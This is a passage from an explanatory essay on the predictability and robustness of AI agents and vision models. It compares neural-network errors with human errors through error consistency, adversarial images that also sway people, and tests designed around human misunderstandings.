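Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, with Claude models doing best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Users of the agents tested on GAIA would therefore be better able to estimate how often they fail, but not to predict when. Discrimination on τ-bench started from a low level, and for most models there, accepting only high-confidence results worked no better than accepting results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

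The researchers measured robustness as the ratio of an agent's accuracy under altered conditions to its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. They made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of data and tool interfaces, and reworded the instructions. Most agents coped well with failing tools and new formats, but rewording affected them much more unevenly. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy from it on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that misreading an instruction does limited damage on τ-bench because the agent has few possible actions, whereas on GAIA it can send a whole web search in the wrong direction.

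The rewording test can change a question's difficulty as well as its wording. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, with instructions to imitate casual typing and keep all the information. In one example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one rewording names Paris, which removes a step. Other rewordings might add difficulty. Scores are also capped at 1, so chance differences between runs would tend to put even a completely robust agent a little below 1. The large drops on GAIA probably reflect real sensitivity to wording, but small differences between models may not.

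Rabanser and colleagues plot predictability and robustness against release date and accuracy, but not against each other, so their plots don't directly show whether more predictable models are more or less robust. Their interactive dashboard of results might make that comparison possible, but with only 15 models from three companies, any correlation would be uncertain.

What they do report gives mixed hints:

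- *Model size.* Calibration and robustness generally improved with size, while consistency often fell. Smaller models were thus more repeatable and less robust, which is the direction the shallow-rule view predicts. But consistency counts repeated successes as well as repeated failures, and larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways.
- *Time.* Predictability improved most clearly on τ-bench, and robustness on GAIA. If one quality drove the other, they should have improved together on the same tasks.
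- *Difficulty.* On harder GAIA tasks, the agents' confidence ratings became somewhat less accurate, while robustness showed no systematic change.

The overall predictability score would also be a poor measure to correlate with robustness. It is 1 minus the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence rating and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports its true success rate $a$ gets a score of $1 - a(1-a)$. That is 0.79 for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and about 0.95 for one that succeeds 95% of the time, although neither agent's ratings distinguish its successes from its failures. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid using the Brier score to compare language models. If more accurate models were also more robust, the predictability score would rise with robustness even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

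The study excludes attacks, so it covers only part of robustness. A confidence rating that works for ordinary customers might fail when someone writes requests meant to mislead the agent, and Tramèr's result on detectors is a reason to expect that predicting failures is much harder under attack.

A better test of the pessimistic argument would compare models with equal accuracy. Researchers would measure what share of each model's errors recur, then check whether models with more recurring errors lose more accuracy when the questions are reworded, come from a different source or are altered by an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues have already run 15 models repeatedly and on reworded tasks, so part of this test may need only a new analysis of their data.

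## Comparison with human errors

People also make predictable mistakes, yet they cope with many input changes that cause neural networks to fail. A regular pattern of errors therefore does not imply low robustness.

### The argument from human bias

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with outward-pointing arrowheads looks shorter than an equally long line with inward-pointing ones. Most people see the lines this way even after measuring them, so the error is repeatable and predictable.

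Belief bias is a similar weakness in reasoning. Many people accept the argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" because its conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow from the premises (the flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies). They judge the argument by how believable its conclusion is, a cue that often accompanies good reasoning. This is a surface rule much like the word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues tested with HANS.

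These examples cast doubt on the inference from predictable errors to low robustness. A defender of the pessimistic reading can reply that robustness depends on which errors a system makes. Few everyday tasks depend on comparing lines with arrowheads, but animals often stand on unusual backgrounds. Likewise, the cow and camel classifier that was blind to breed still worked when the backgrounds changed, while the one that relied on backgrounds failed.

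The reply is good, but it keeps only part of the original argument. If robustness depends on how often a shift produces the inputs that a system gets wrong, the predictability of those errors doesn't affect it. Still, a network or person with a predictable failure pattern will do badly on a shift that produces many inputs fitting that pattern. Someone with belief bias, for example, will do badly on a logic test full of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, however well they recognise animals in fog.

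### Measuring whether errors coincide

The reply also raises an empirical question, which is whether people and networks fail on the same inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* to measure this. Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, they should agree on a share

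$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two observers are each right on 80% of pictures. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, the score is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 12% of the pictures, three times the 4% expected by chance. A score of 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

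The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gives, so two observers who call the same cat a "truck" and a "clock" count as agreeing. A high score also doesn't prove that two observers use the same method, since different methods can fail on the same items.

Unequal accuracy limits the score as well. Suppose a person is right on 80% of pictures and a network on 95%, and the person also fails on every picture that the network gets wrong. They agree on 85% of pictures and would agree on 77% by chance, so the score is only about 0.35. A network that makes far fewer mistakes than people can't score highly, even if people make all the same mistakes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a proposal to correct for this by rescaling the score between its theoretical limits, but most published figures use the original version.

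### What vision models score

In the 2020 study, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues compared their answers with those of 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, pairs of people scored 0.331 on average, but a ResNet-50 paired with a person scored only 0.068. These scores are hard to interpret because a picture of a cat with elephant skin has no obviously right answer. But the scores between networks and people were also close to zero on line drawings, which don't have this problem.

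The networks agreed with one another more than people did. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, had an agreement score of 0.711 with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.066 with people. AlexNet, from 2012, agreed with people slightly more, at 0.080.

At that point, the networks shared errors more strongly than people did and were also less accurate on the altered pictures, as the pessimistic reading predicts. On silhouettes, for instance, the networks averaged 54% and people averaged 75%.

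In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models matched or beat people on most sets but still made different mistakes. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, was much more accurate than people overall, yet had low error consistency with them. So a network doesn't need human-like errors to withstand these distortions.

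Using the same cues as people isn't enough to make a network robust. The more strongly a network was adversarially trained, the more it preferred shape to texture, as people do. But it also became more vulnerable to random degradation of the picture, and rotating pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

More accurate models made more human-like errors on five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic, because models had become more accurate than people on those 12 sets, and a gap in accuracy lowers the score for error similarity.

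Geirhos and colleagues suggest that different networks share errors because they trained on similar data and learned the same shortcuts. If so, two copies of one network trained on very different pictures should agree less than two different networks trained on the same pictures, and the team reports evidence of this. The evidence counts against explanations based on architecture, but it doesn't favor the shallow-rule view over the fragile-feature view, which also predicts that networks with the same training data will share errors.

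Newer models score somewhat higher. The table gives results for the same 17 sets from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 71% |
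| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Earlier researchers had attributed Imagen's more human-like errors to its having learned to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. The human eye loses fine detail too, especially when a picture appears only briefly. Blurring the pictures before OpenCLIP classified them raised its score for human-like errors from 0.28 to 0.37 without retraining.

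Blurring also brought OpenCLIP's accuracy down to the human level, which by itself makes a higher score possible. The drop in accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation, because Imagen was about as accurate as people and scored only 0.31. The team also calculated that the highest possible score on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that the maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a perfectly robust model would fail this test of human likeness.

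Scores vary widely on other tests. On *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of distorted pictures, models scored between 0.15 and 0.45 when compared with people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, reports 0.470 for GPT-5 and 0.453 for a version of CLIP, against a human ceiling of 0.489. Both scores are close to the ceiling, but the 95% range for GPT-5's accuracy is 70% to 87%, which suggests a small test. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) warns that error consistency is noisy and can need hundreds of trials per condition. In chart reading, every model in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) fell far short of the agreement that human variability would allow.

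### Attacks on networks that also sway people

Error consistency compares errors on pictures not designed to fool a particular network. Adversarial examples seem to show a larger difference between people and networks, because people usually see nothing wrong with them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such examples can also fool people.

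Researchers added a layer to each of ten CNNs that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then designed changes to pictures that fooled all ten networks at once. The changes shifted pixel values by up to 32 steps on a 256-step scale, so they were visible, but people with enough time could still recognise the animal or vegetable. Thirty-eight people then saw the pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

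Any kind of noise might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise. To control for this, the researchers also tested pictures with each pattern of changes added upside down, which kept the pattern's size but removed its effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the original patterns than with the inverted ones.

In another test, neither of the answers people could choose was correct. They might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. This suggests the attack pushed people towards a particular error, rather than only making the picture harder to recognise.

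Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps. Nearly 400 people took part in each of the main experiments. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, that attacks had pushed towards different classes, and chose the version that looked more like a cat.

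People's choices followed the attacks slightly more often than chance. With changes of only 2 steps, they chose the expected version 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to design the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. When people only had to name the object, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

These experiments show that people and networks share a bias, which is much weaker than sharing a failure. People seem to respond to some of the patterns that cause networks to make errors, but give them so little weight that they nearly always judge the object by its visible shape. If so, people can be robust without ignoring fragile patterns completely. A network might become more robust by weighting these patterns differently, though the experiments don't show how to train it to.

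The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain may protect people, but these connections have little time to act when a picture appears briefly. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be vulnerable to other attacks that can't be found by attacking feedforward networks.

### Guessing what a network will answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict a network's mistakes. Their first experiment used 48 strange patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. About 200 people saw each pattern with the network's label and a random alternative, and guessed which label the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When people chose among all 48 labels, 88%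 of participants matched the network more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the last figure counts the people who agreed with the network rather than the answers that matched. Someone who matched the network on 2 of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed. The average person matched the network on about 10% of pictures, compared with about 2% expected by chance, and nobody matched it on half of them.

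Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternatives harder to rule out. For a picture of a glowing orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but 28.5% of the time with the harder ones, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On new patterns resembling television static, people did no better than chance.

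The two studies are compatible if people can see hints of the network's label but not enough to distinguish it from similar labels. Even the original result offers little support for the engineering view, because the participants knew that the machine had given a surprising answer and only had to guess which one. An engineer needs to know *whether* a network will fail, and in Carlini's challenge people forecast language models' successes only slightly better than chance.

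Another experiment used patterns that several networks labelled the same way. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. Networks can therefore often share an error that people would rarely make.

### Performance and competence

All these comparisons face a difficulty that the psychologist Chaz Firestone raised in 2020. A system's *performance* on a test may not reflect its *competence*, which is what it knows or is able to do. For example, a person who misreads a sign in the dark may be able to read perfectly well. A network's strange error might also come from the test conditions, in which case it would be poor evidence that the network uses a surface rule.

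Networks in these studies must pick a label for every picture, even meaningless patterns. Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a network with a fixed list of labels has no way to express the difference.

Constraints on people also affect the comparison. Some adversarial changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, so a person's immunity to them is not evidence of how people recognise objects. People who see a picture for a fifth of a second may do worse than they could with more time, which makes it easier for a network to seem superhuman.

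The choice of test pictures can also create a difference between human and machine results. In a 2016 study, Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. On a scale from 0 to 1, the last small cut reduced recognition by 0.71 in people but by only 0.14 in computer vision systems. The researchers had chosen the crops at the point where people failed, so the larger drop in people does not by itself show that they use features the machines miss. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that when a machine's failures determined the crops instead, a network showed a moderately large drop and people a small one.

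The blurring experiment also supports Firestone's point, since some of the difference between OpenCLIP's errors and people's disappeared when the network received less detailed pictures. But the distinction can't explain every failure. Dujmović and colleagues note that changing an object's colour or pose can also fool networks, and people can see those changes clearly.

A network's failures are a problem for anyone who relies on it, whatever their cause. The distinction between failures of performance and failures of competence matters more for the supposed limit on robustness, because changing the conditions may fix a failure of performance, while a failure of competence calls for new training or a different design. To keep the distinction from becoming an excuse, anyone who defends a network by blaming a constraint on its performance should have to name the constraint and show that the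 failure goes away without it.

### Whether fragile patterns are real

In a 2020 paper on adversarial examples, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that patterns people can't see may not be meaningless, because networks may be detecting features that are useful for prediction but that people can't interpret. He built on work such as that of Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks on fragile patterns alone. We then need a way to tell whether such features exist in the world or are artefacts of the network's processing.

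A pattern can be useful for prediction and still be an artefact of how a network processes pictures. Lens flare, for example, is an artefact of the camera, but it reliably indicates a bright light in or near the frame. Someone who used it to predict sunny weather would often be right, until they changed the lens. A fragile pattern could similarly predict the label only for networks that process pictures in similar ways.

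A pattern can be real even if people can't see it, since instruments routinely detect things that people can't. A better test is whether very different systems respond to the pattern in the same way. Veerabadran and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Attacks designed with convolutional networks and attacks designed with self-attention networks, which have a very different design, both swayed people in the intended direction. They conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images.

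The static-like patterns of Dujmović and colleagues are more likely to be artefacts, because people couldn't match them to the network's labels at all. The term "fragile pattern" probably covers both artefacts and real patterns. The difference matters for repair, because removing an artefact should reduce accuracy only slightly, while removing a real pattern discards information.

### Tests designed for human misunderstandings

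Exams work partly because human errors are predictable. Many children who misunderstand fractions add the tops and the bottoms separately, and get 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. A teacher who knows the common misunderstandings can write a short exam in which each misunderstanding leads to at least one wrong answer. A child who gets everything right probably understands fractions, even though the exam covers only a few of the possible sums.

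*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis and colleagues, argues that exams written for people may not show whether a language model understands a subject. These exams are valid tests of a model only if it misunderstands things in the ways people do. Suppose a model adds fractions correctly unless a denominator is a prime number above 50. Teachers don't test for this mistake because children don't make it, so the model gets full marks.

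This strengthens the reply that the kind of errors a system makes is what matters. A model and a child with the same score can have very different chances of failing on the next problem, because the exam has ruled out the child's likely errors but not the model's. It also supports part of the engineering view. People's errors are easier to test for because they are predictable, and a model's errors would be too if researchers knew them equally well.

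One answer to the argument is to design tests for the kinds of errors models make. HANS did this for three surface rules and found failures that ordinary tests had missed. But someone has to think of each rule before testing for it, and a new model may have different weaknesses.

Another answer, based on Firestone's distinction, is that a model that passes an exam and then gets an easy sum wrong may just have slipped, as a person might. As with the Tower of Hanoi, one wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether the model slipped or lacks the rule, but asking the question several times in different words can help.
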